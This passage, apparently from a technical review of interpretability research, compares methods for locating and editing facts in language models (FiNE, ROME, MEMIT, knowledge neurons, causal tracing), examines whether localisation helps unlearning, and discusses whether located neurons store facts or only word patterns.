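Pan and colleagues also present an editor of their own, FiNE, that keeps the idea of choosing single neurons but replaces the fixed embeddings with trained vectors. It scores every MLP neuron at the prediction position by

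$$c_i = n_i\,(v_i \cdot u_w)$$

where $n_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ its output row and $u_w$ the output embedding of a token $w$ in the old answer. Apart from the final normalisation, this is what the neuron adds directly to the token's logit. Like Yu and Ananiadou's score, it suits gated neurons with activations of either sign. FiNE takes the five highest-scoring neurons for each token of the old answer, from all layers except the last three.

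It then adds a separate vector $z_i$ to each selected row. Gradient descent trains these vectors together, for at most 50 steps, to raise the probability of the new answer. Two other loss terms discourage changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt and stop it from repeating the new answer. Because the training uses the neurons' actual activations, it finds the right sign for each vector and does not depend on which embedding matrix is used to represent words. In Llama-2, an average edit changes about 97,000 weights (roughly 24 rows), compared with 45 million for ROME.

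The next table gives the results for false facts. One test of portability uses another name for the subject. Specificity here means that answers to other questions about the same subject do not change.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Other names for the subject | Specificity, other relations | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, KN edit | 18.1 | 17.9 | 80.2 | 580.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 | 600.0 |
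| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 591.6 |
| GPT-J, FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 545.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, KN edit | 21.3 | 21.8 | 73.7 | 561.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 | 577.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 | 561.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 542.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, KN edit | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 | 593.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 591.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 39.5 | 570.1 |
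| Llama-3-8B, FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 567.1 |

Pan and colleagues treat the KN edit's specificity as invalid, since an edit that doesn't work is unlikely to disturb other facts. FiNE combines high efficacy with much higher specificity than ROME and MEMIT. In one example, the researchers edited Llama-2 to give Galician as the official language of the Soviet Union. After the ROME edit, the model gave the country's capital as A Coruña, a city in Galicia, while after the FiNE edit it still answered "Moscow". ROME's formula predicts this failure, because its change affects every prompt about the subject.

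FiNE helps less with conclusions that follow from the new fact. On questions that require a further step of reasoning, Llama-2 scored 26.2% before editing, 35.1% after ROME and 41.5% after FiNE. On a separate test of logical consequences, the scores were 26.1%, 25.8% and 28.8%, so neither editor made much difference. Putting examples of the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 70.2% on that test.

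### How much comes from locating?

Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE with randomly chosen neurons and otherwise left it unchanged.

| Model and neurons | Efficacy | Other names for the subject | Specificity, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, located | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J, random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, located | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
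| Llama-3-8B, located | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

In both Llama models, editing almost any set of neurons can produce the new answer if the vectors are trained. The KN edit, which uses neurons selected for the fact but fixed vectors, had an efficacy of 21.3% in Llama-2. This poor result is therefore more likely due to the fixed vectors than to the choice of neurons, although FiNE also edits more neurons per fact than the KN edit usually does.

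FiNE also keeps most of its lead over ROME in specificity when it edits random neurons. Locating the neurons raises specificity by 3.2 points in Llama-2 and 6.4 in Llama-3 but lowers it by 0.8 in GPT-J, while the gap between FiNE and ROME is more than 40 points in all three models. Locating helps most when the prompt uses another name for the subject, where it adds between 10.6 and 29.8 points.

In the same kind of test, removing ROME's locating step lowered efficacy by only two or three points and raised specificity by 12 to 14 points. But fluency dropped sharply, from 577.3 to 517.1 in Llama-2, so editing the traced layer does seem to preserve the quality of the text.

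Another experiment better separates the effect of the layer from that of the kind of edit. Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of Llama-2, the layer that ROME uses. The two editors then had almost the same efficacy (99.0% and 98.7%) and did about equally well with other names for the subject (73.7% and 72.2%). But FiNE's specificity was 80.2%, compared with ROME's 49.1%, so most of its advantage in specificity does not depend on the layer. Moving FiNE up to layer 25 raised its score with other names to 85.8% and its specificity to 95.4%. Upper layers are therefore better for this kind of edit, which is consistent with knowledge attribution usually finding neurons in those layers.

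The top layers are an exception. When FiNE could also select neurons in the last three layers, Llama-2's fluency fell from 547.6 to 407.9 and its specificity from 92.6% to 75.5%. Knowledge attribution tended to select neurons in BERT's top layers, so edits guided by it may well fall where they do the most damage.

FiNE supports knowledge attribution only indirectly, because it scores neurons by their direct contribution to the answer, ignoring how later layers process their output, whereas knowledge attribution uses integrated gradients. Pan and colleagues did not test their trained vectors on neurons chosen by knowledge attribution. That test would have separated the effect of the KN edit's choice of neurons from the effect of its rule for changing them.

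FiNE's lower fluency is also a drawback. The fluency score may not reflect damage that readers notice. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had similar scores in GPT-2 XL, but Meng and colleagues' 15 volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

### Which facts does the specificity test cover?

KnowEdit and CounterFact test for different kinds of damage. CounterFact's specificity prompts are always about a different subject from the one edited, while in the three KnowEdit datasets that Pan and colleagues used, only 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.0% of them are. An edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris could fail on KnowEdit by changing other facts about the Space Needle, or on CounterFact by changing facts about other landmarks.

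| Prompt after the edit | Change caused by ROME | Change caused by FiNE | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle has a height of | Nearly the full change | Small, if the chosen neurons are inactive | KnowEdit |
| Pike Place Market is in the city of | Small, if the two names activate different neurons | Possibly large, because the chosen neurons promote "Seattle" | CounterFact |

ROME did well on CounterFact, where its specificity in GPT-2 XL was within three points of the unedited model's, but badly on KnowEdit. Pan and colleagues reported FiNE's results only on KnowEdit, so its high specificity was measured on the test that suits it better. FiNE picks neurons that directly favour the old answer, and many of these are probably active for anything in Seattle. Editing their rows could therefore make the model place Pike Place Market in Paris too. Until someone runs FiNE on CounterFact,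 its advantage over ROME is limited to one of the two kinds of specificity an edit should have.

### Editing the relation instead of the subject

Researchers usually use both locating methods to study which object a model associates with a subject. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) introduced RaKE, a dataset that also contains edits and tests aimed at the relation. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the subject and relation views. They began with 1,207 facts and repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject.

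The strong effects moved to the early layers at the relation words, the middle attention layers at the last of those words, and the last layers at the prediction position. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge about relations in attention as well as in MLPs. The traces support the weaker claim that a trace with noise on the subject covers only part of how a model reaches its answer. Noise on different words removes different information, so it should produce a different map even if the stored fact is in the same place.

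They then edited GPT-2 XL using both the entity and the relation. The table gives efficacy in per cent for test questions about the entity and for those about the relation.

| Edit | Entity test | Relation test |
|---|---|---|
| Relation, KN edit | 22.53 | 97.52 |
| Relation, ROME | 27.92 | 99.99 |
| Relation, MEMIT | 24.15 | 91.36 |
| Entity, ROME | 99.93 | 96.12 |
| Entity, MEMIT | 93.88 | 97.28 |

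The KN edit's score of 97.52% on relations is not good evidence that KN edits work for relations. Every editor scores above 91% on the relation test, whether it edited the entity or the relation, and MEMIT scores higher after editing the entity. Wei and colleagues give no score for the unedited model, which might already pass most of these tests.

The entity tests are more informative. After a relation edit, their scores are close to the 22.2% that unedited GPT-2 XL gets on CounterFact. If the two tests are comparable, relation edits barely changed the model's answers about the entity. Wei and colleagues infer that models represent entities and relations separately. But the edits may only have changed the model's responses to the prompts used in training, and neither kind of edit may have changed a fact that both prompts share.

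## Does tracing a fact tell an editor which layer to change?

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, so its edits should work best where the traces are strongest. Meng and colleagues tested this by running ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at the 18th layer (layer 17 when counting from 0), which is also the centre of the MLP effect in the traces.

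The finding about which token to edit has held up better than the finding about which layer. Park and Jo ran a similar test with MEMIT on 500 CounterFact facts in LLaDA and Dream. In both models, edits worked best at the last subject token, fairly well at the first, and much worse after the subject. They then moved a four-layer editing window through each network. In LLaDA, edit success rose and fell with the tracing effect (a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers), but in Dream the two matched much less closely. Edits succeeded over a wide range of layers in both models, and Park and Jo chose the layers by making trial edits.

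All these comparisons average over many facts, so they show whether tracing finds a good region for a model. An editor might also want to know whether to change a different layer for a fact about the Space Needle than for one about the Eiffel Tower.

### Tracing and editing the same fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs and measured the share of the lost probability that came back. For each layer, they kept the largest share found at any token.

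With GPT-J's layers numbered from 1 to 28, MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 9 and ROME usually edits layer 6. The traces of many facts peaked outside this range, at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peaks depend partly on how many layers are restored at once.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

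$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is about 0.90. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its score when ROME edits layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing is a good guide for single facts.

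They also used regressions to predict the scores from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that each regression explains. The paraphrase score is the same measure on reworded prompts.

| Predictors | Rewrite score | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0.947 | 0.279 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.303 |

In a regression that already includes the edited layer, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variation in rewrite scores. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing gives no insight into which MLP layer to edit.

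ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation behind the layer's $R^2$ of 0.947 probably comes from the contrast between layer 28 and the rest. Edits at layer 28 score low because ROME writes the new fact at the last subject token, and no later attention layer can carry it to the prediction position. The high $R^2$ therefore does not mean that the choice among the other layers matters much for efficacy. Nearly all edits at those layers succeeded, which also left little for tracing to predict.

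The paraphrase scores are a fairer test because the layer explains much less of their variation. Tracing explains another 2.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant but small. The regression fits a separate slope for each layer, so this gain does not show whether a stronger trace is associated with better or worse edits.

The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for a window of ten layers, and when the researchers used only the tracing effect at the last subject token. They considered whether most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit would hit part of them, so they checked the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ for the rewrite score only from 0.927 to 0.929.

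### Would tracing help with a different kind of edit?

Because tracing measures what restores the old answer while ROME inserts a new one, Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, using ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The last column gives the largest increase in $R^2$, across these editors, from adding tracing results as a predictor of the rewrite score.

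| Task | Goal for the Space Needle | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Paris" more likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Seattle" more likely while noise hides the subject | 0.032 |

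Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure. This is the most surprising result, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

Only fact forcing showed a link that Hase and colleagues count as a success, and only with fine-tuning. $R^2$ rose from 0.634 to 0.666 with fine-tuning of five layers, but by just 0.003 with ROME. The link seems to come from the noisy subject, because fact amplification has the same target without the noise and showed a weaker link. Fact forcing is also almost the same problem as tracing. Both involve changing the MLP outputs to try to recover "Seattle" from a damaged prompt, though tracing copies in the clean outputs while fine-tuning has to learn suitable weights. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for this task an editor would do better to ignore the trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

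### A good region on average

The results of Meng and colleagues and of Hase and colleagues are compatible. Suppose the traces of seven facts peak at layer 6 and those of three others at layer 18, but edits to any of the ten carry over to 90% of rewordings at layer 6 and 60% at layer 18. The average trace and the average edit success both favour layer 6. But anyone who followed the individual traces would edit three of the facts at layer 18 and get worse results for those three.

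Editing every fact at the same layer may work almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* compares the best layer for each fact, found by trying them all, with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The editor is R-ROME, a version of ROME that uses averaged keys more consistently. The table gives efficacy in per cent.

| Model | CounterFact, best layer for each fact | CounterFact, one layer | WikiBio, best layer for each fact | WikiBio, one layer |
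|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.00 | 98.71 | 88.97 | 82.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.00 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 99.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 92.96 | 85.38 |

On CounterFact, even choosing the best layer for each fact could raise efficacy by at most 1.3 points. There is more room for improvement on WikiBio, which has longer texts. There may also be more room to improve generalisation, which this comparison did not use to choose the layers.

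The same paper reports that layers chosen by tracing do better than random ones but are often not the best. On WikiBio, tracing led to an efficacy of 68.94% in GPT-2 XL, well below the 82.56% of the best single layer. The paper proposes choosing the layer $L$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}_i)\cdot \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\theta_L$ stands for the layer's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss and $i$ runs over a sample of facts. The sum is large if learning the old answers and learning the new ones would push the same weights in the same direction. Unlike tracing, this score measures how the weights would respond to training. On GPT-2 XL, the layers it selected had overall scores about 1.9% higher on average than those selected by tracing. It was also at least 30 times as fast as trying every layer.

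The best layer also depends on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J describe each subject before the edit, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to those descriptions. Later layers generally did better on this measure, called essence drift, while earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores.

### Why can an edit work where the trace is weak?

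Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, since all layers add to the same residual stream. For example, if layers 10 to 15 raise the logit of "Seattle" by 6, an edit at layer 5 or layer 20 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 10 can change the answer without removing what those layers contribute.

ROME is well suited to this because it trains its value vector until the model outputs "Paris". The training only requires that later layers can use what the edit adds, which is possible almost anywhere in the network except the end. The edited layer doesn't need to have supplied "Seattle" originally.

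Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related mechanism in interventions on a subspace, meaning a few directions in a model's activations. Even if the subspace seems to represent the relevant feature, the intervention can change the output as intended by activating what they call a dormant parallel pathway. They connect this to rank-one fact editing, the kind ROME does, and offer it as an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. On this account, the edit may produce "Paris" through a pathway that the model didn't use to produce "Seattle".

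Edits succeed at many layers, which fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. They could reply that they never expected each fact to have its own layer. But if any middle layer can take a new fact, a successful edit at layer 17 does not show that the old fact was there, which weakens the case for using edits to confirm traces. Edits also succeed well outside the middle layers, since ROME had rewrite scores above 96% in GPT-J as early as layer 1 and as late as layer 25.

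Meng and colleagues based the conjecture partly on a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, but Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that one cannot swap layers arbitrarily without greatly damaging the model. Both readings could be right if swapping neighbouring layers is mostly harmless but moving a layer a long way is not. Layers within a small region might then be interchangeable, but this would not explain why edits work across nearly the whole network.

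### Has anyone run this test on knowledge neurons?

No one seems to have run an equivalent of Hase and colleagues' test on knowledge neurons. Such a test would apply one editor to several groups of neurons for each fact and check whether groups with higher attribution scores give better edits. Dai and colleagues showed that silencing or amplifying the selected neurons changes the answer. But as Hase and colleagues point out, experiments of this kind don't show that success increases with the score, that the selected parts are necessary, or that they are the best place to edit.

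Hase and colleagues ran one test that resembles knowledge attribution. They set five neighbouring MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in a normal run, rather than restoring states in a noisy one, and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The size of the drop also failed to predict at which layers ROME would succeed. Knowledge attribution uses the same zero baseline but scores single neurons at the prediction position, so this result does not settle whether knowledge neurons predict which layer to edit.

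The FiNE test comes closer because its unit is the neuron, but it compares only one set of located neurons with one random set.

### Removing facts instead of changing them

Unlearning means removing specific information from a trained model without retraining it. Many methods first locate the information and then change only the weights where they find it. *SIMU* (2025) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that scores each neuron's part in remembering the data by adding up gradients, much as knowledge attribution does. The paper notes that most work of this kind used models such as BERT, so how well the methods transfer to decoders is largely unknown.

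Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested localisation on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They used questions about fictitious authors and tried to remove a tenth of them. Three existing methods each selected 10% of the value vectors (the rows $v_i$, each belonging to one neuron), and the researchers changed only those. The scores below measure the trade-off between forgetting the chosen facts and retaining the rest throughout unlearning (higher is better).

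| How the value vectors were chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| By activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random vectors did best in both models, although their lead over WAGLE in Llama was tiny. This could simply mean that the three methods locate facts badly, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew where the facts to forget were stored. They trained each model on the facts to keep, then froze everything except a random 10% of the value vectors and trained it on the facts to forget. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same vectors or a random set of the same size elsewhere.

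Knowing the true location made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods. The average trade-off scores for the true and random locations differed by at most 0.007. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so there could still be a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

Of these tests, this one is the closest to a test of knowledge neurons, but it uses far larger sets of neurons. Ten per cent of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B is about 46,000, whereas Dai and colleagues aimed for two to five neurons per fact. A random set that large may contain enough useful neurons to suppress almost any answer. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that facts trained into a restricted set of weights may differ from facts learned in ordinary training.

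Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, found that the true location of information can matter when someone tries to recover it. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to store invented people's personal details in known sets of individual weights, mixing in ordinary text to preserve the models' general abilities. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

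For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It made the model stop giving the addresses but changed weights almost indiscriminately. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, was the worst of the methods at making the model forget. Boglioni and colleagues used it on early-to-middle layers, which they chose based on earlier work without tracing their own models.

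They also built a method that was given the location of the right weights and changed only those. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on other people's details and prompted it repeatedly for the deleted details. Models edited at the true location leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, they were no more resistant than models edited with SimNPO.

Lee and colleagues tested how well the model forgot and retained information, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten information could return. Many different changes can suppress an answer, but a change made away from where the information is stored may leave it in place for later training to expose. However, Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared different unlearning algorithms. Running the same algorithm on an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did,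 would show more clearly how much of the benefit comes from the location.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and algorithms. With all three algorithms tested, models that kept different knowledge more separate had a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining. Even finding the right location may therefore be of limited use if the model also uses the same weights for facts it should keep.

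## Do the located parts store a fact or only favour a word?

If silencing a neuron makes "Dublin" less likely, the neuron may link Ireland to its capital, or it may promote the names of capitals whatever the country. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLP weights hold only "token expression patterns" (regularities in how words go together), which they don't consider knowledge. To test this, they applied both locating methods to grammar. If the methods locate a rule of English as neatly as they locate a fact, a successful search doesn't show that the model stores a fact there.

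### One neuron for "this", another for "these"

The test sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs with "this", "that", "these" or "those", which gave 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT-base with the same settings.

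One neuron in layer 9 qualified for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". A neuron in layer 10 qualified for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of those with "that" and none of those with "these" or "those", although the paper's appendix gives 88% and 81% for the singular words. A neuron in layer 11 qualified about as often for the singular words, but the researchers excluded it by hand because it also appeared in 3% of the combinations with "these" and silencing it did not separate singular from plural words well.

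Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural words tested, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find it. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron responds to superficial cues, such as how often words occur together, rather than the grammatical rule. Intervening on the neurons rarely changed which of the two forms BERT ranked higher. BERT ranked the correct form higher in 100% of the pairs before the intervention and 94.8% after it, and in three similar tests the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 points.

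To compare grammar with facts, the researchers measured how similar the attribution scores are across a group of $n$ prompts. They scaled each prompt's list of scores to length one, combined the lists into a matrix and took its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The result is 1 if all the prompts have the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common.

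| Model | Determiner–noun agreement | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that grammar and facts are localised to a similar degree, and suggest that one mechanism may handle both. The score ranges for BERT and Llama-2 fit this conclusion, but in GPT-2 every factual relation scored higher than every determiner test. The grammar neurons were mostly in BERT's top layers, as were the neurons for facts, and most of the grammar neurons listed for Llama-2 are in its last two layers. Silencing them had a weaker effect in Llama-2, which the researchers attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

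### Edits that do not reverse

When Niu and colleagues used causal tracing on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 XL, however, the MLP effect was strongest around layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect, which peaked at about layer 25. For facts, the MLP effect usually peaks first. They take this difference, together with some factual traces that also have a late MLP effect, as evidence that the division of labour between MLPs and attention is unstable. But Meng and colleagues proposed that division for facts, not for grammar. If grammar and facts produce different traces, that is a reason to doubt that one mechanism handles both.

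The researchers then tested whether ROME edits carry over to reversed facts and to synonyms. In one reversal test, they edited a model to make Rome the capital of Canada and checked whether it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". In one synonym test, they changed a person's field from philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher".

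| Test | Number of facts | Success in GPT-2 XL | Success in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, after editing "[city] is the capital of" | 234 | 23.71% | 33.40% |
| Reversal, after editing "The capital of [country] is" | 703 | 25.17% | 33.64% |
| Synonym, from field of work to occupation | 568 | 52.35% | 58.36% |

Efficacy on the edited prompts was between 96% and 100%. Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes associations between particular tokens rather than the underlying fact.

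The reversal test is harder than it needs to be because the model already links Rome with Italy. The edit contains no information about Italy, and under a specificity test, it would count as damage if the model stopped naming Rome as Italy's capital. A model that kept the old fact and also learned the new one would have two correct answers to "Rome is the capital of", and it would fail the reversal test if it preferred the older one. Using cities that are not already capitals would remove this conflict.

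ROME's procedure also makes failure on the reversal test likely, because an edit to "The capital of Canada is" depends on the neuron activations at "Canada", and the reversed prompt doesn't contain that word. Meng and colleagues themselves reported that their edits work in one direction only. They would explain this by saying that the model stores "Canada's capital" and "the country whose capital is Rome" as two separate associations, each of which needs its own edit. The reversal test can't distinguish this explanation from the view that the model stores no facts.

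The synonym results are less damaging than the paper suggests, since more than half of the edits carried over. However, "linguistics" and "linguist" are closely related words, so an edit that favours one may also favour the other, and the results table doesn't show how often the unedited models already preferred the new occupation. In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Such examples may not be typical, since most ROME edits in the comparison by Pan and colleagues carried over to other names for the subject.

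### What would count as storing a fact?

A mechanism shared by grammar and facts could still store facts. An associative memory maps one vector to another, and the same matrix can map "horses" to a plural determiner and the Space Needle to Seattle. But the search finds a few neurons in the top layers for "these", a word chosen by a grammatical rule, just as it does for a fact. The small number of neurons and their location are therefore not evidence that they store facts.

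Part of the disagreement is over what "knowledge" means. Meng and colleagues claim that the weights of certain MLPs turn a representation of a subject into properties of that subject. Niu and colleagues set a higher standard, under which knowledge should survive when a fact is reversed and when a word is replaced by a synonym. A model that stored many one-way associations tied to particular names could meet the first standard and fail the second.

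The case against fact storage is strongest for knowledge neurons. The plural neuron passed the search and still affected words such as "scattered", so a neuron that passes the search for a fact might also only promote a group of words. The case against storage in the middle layers is weaker because it rests mainly on edits. When an edit doesn't carry over to the reversed statement of a fact, that shows a limit of the editor, and the original fact might still have come from the edited layer. A direct test of storage would have to examine facts the model learned in training, not facts that ROME added.

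### Neurons that change with the wording

If a few neurons store a fact, then every wording of the fact should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with PARAREL prompts. They found the knowledge neurons for each wording separately and computed a consistency score:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for at least one wording}}$$

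Suppose three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Only one of the eight neurons, neuron 1, appears in two sets, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They repeated the analysis with three locating methods, including the one from Dai and colleagues and AMIG, which the researchers had developed earlier.

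| Model | Inconsistent facts, method of Dai and colleagues | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of the *consistent* facts, method of Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

The last column is more informative than the percentages, which depend on the threshold. Even for facts classed as consistent, about four out of five neurons appeared for only one wording. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in scores between the two groups, but they used the same scores to form the groups, so this adds little.

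The selection rule could cause low consistency. If a neuron's attribution score is just above the cut-off for one wording and just below it for another, the neuron is selected for only one wording, although it contributes almost equally to both. To rule this out, the researchers set the weights of the selected neurons to zero and checked which wordings the model could no longer answer. The table gives the results for inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B. The best score in the first three results columns is 1.

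| Neurons erased | Original wording forgotten | Other wordings forgotten | Unrelated facts kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those that score well across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the others, except for consistent facts, where the effect on other wordings was about as large as on the original (0.30 and 0.28). This is good evidence that the differences between the sets of neurons are real. It also counts against the simplest version of the word-favouring view, since a neuron that merely promoted "Dublin" should help with every wording that ends in "Dublin". Many of these neurons seem to respond to the way a prompt is phrased.

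Chen and colleagues conclude that for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons belong to the query rather than the fact. The last row of the table limits this conclusion. The researchers chose the neurons in that row by the same consistency rule as MATRICE, and erasing them affected the other wordings with little damage to the rest of the model. The different wordings of an inconsistent fact therefore seem to share some neurons, which a search on one wording doesn't single out.

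The researchers also propose that attention selects the neurons for each query. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the activations of the query's knowledge neurons fell, while those of neurons found for other wordings of the query changed little. Some drop is expected because neurons at the prediction position depend on attention for information about the subject. The contrast with the other neurons is more informative, but it doesn't show what the selected neurons store.

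### Sparse features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The same group therefore looked for a different unit of analysis. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that someone trains separately to rewrite a model's activation vector $h$ as a longer vector $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then to reconstruct $h$ from it:

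$$f = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$, where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature and corresponds to a direction in activation space, so one feature can involve many neurons. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing.

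The study used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each fact, the researchers selected the most active features and compared them with neurons chosen by AMIG. They measured how much removing each group lowered the probability of the answer. They also gave GPT-4o mini examples of facts that activated each unit and asked it to predict when the unit would be active. Each unit's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The figures below are approximate, and the features are those of the residual stream after the MLP.

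| Measure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the answer's probability, all selected units removed | 85% | 45% |
| Fall in the answer's probability, one unit removed | 60% | 20% |
| Predictability of activations | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. The researchers removed neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. They removed features by replacing the whole activation vector with a reconstruction from the remaining features, so any reconstruction error also contributes to the fall. A control should replace the vector with a reconstruction from all the features. The residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers, whereas a neuron belongs to one MLP. But features of the MLP activations did almost as well, so this difference probably explains only part of the gap.

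In another test, the researchers varied the share of prompts from five chosen relations. The features linked to those relations became more active as the share rose and were almost inactive without such prompts, while the neurons were active throughout. But the features had been selected for being active on those facts, whereas the neurons had been selected by attribution. The test also compares relations, so a feature that responds to every question about official languages would pass without storing any particular country's language.

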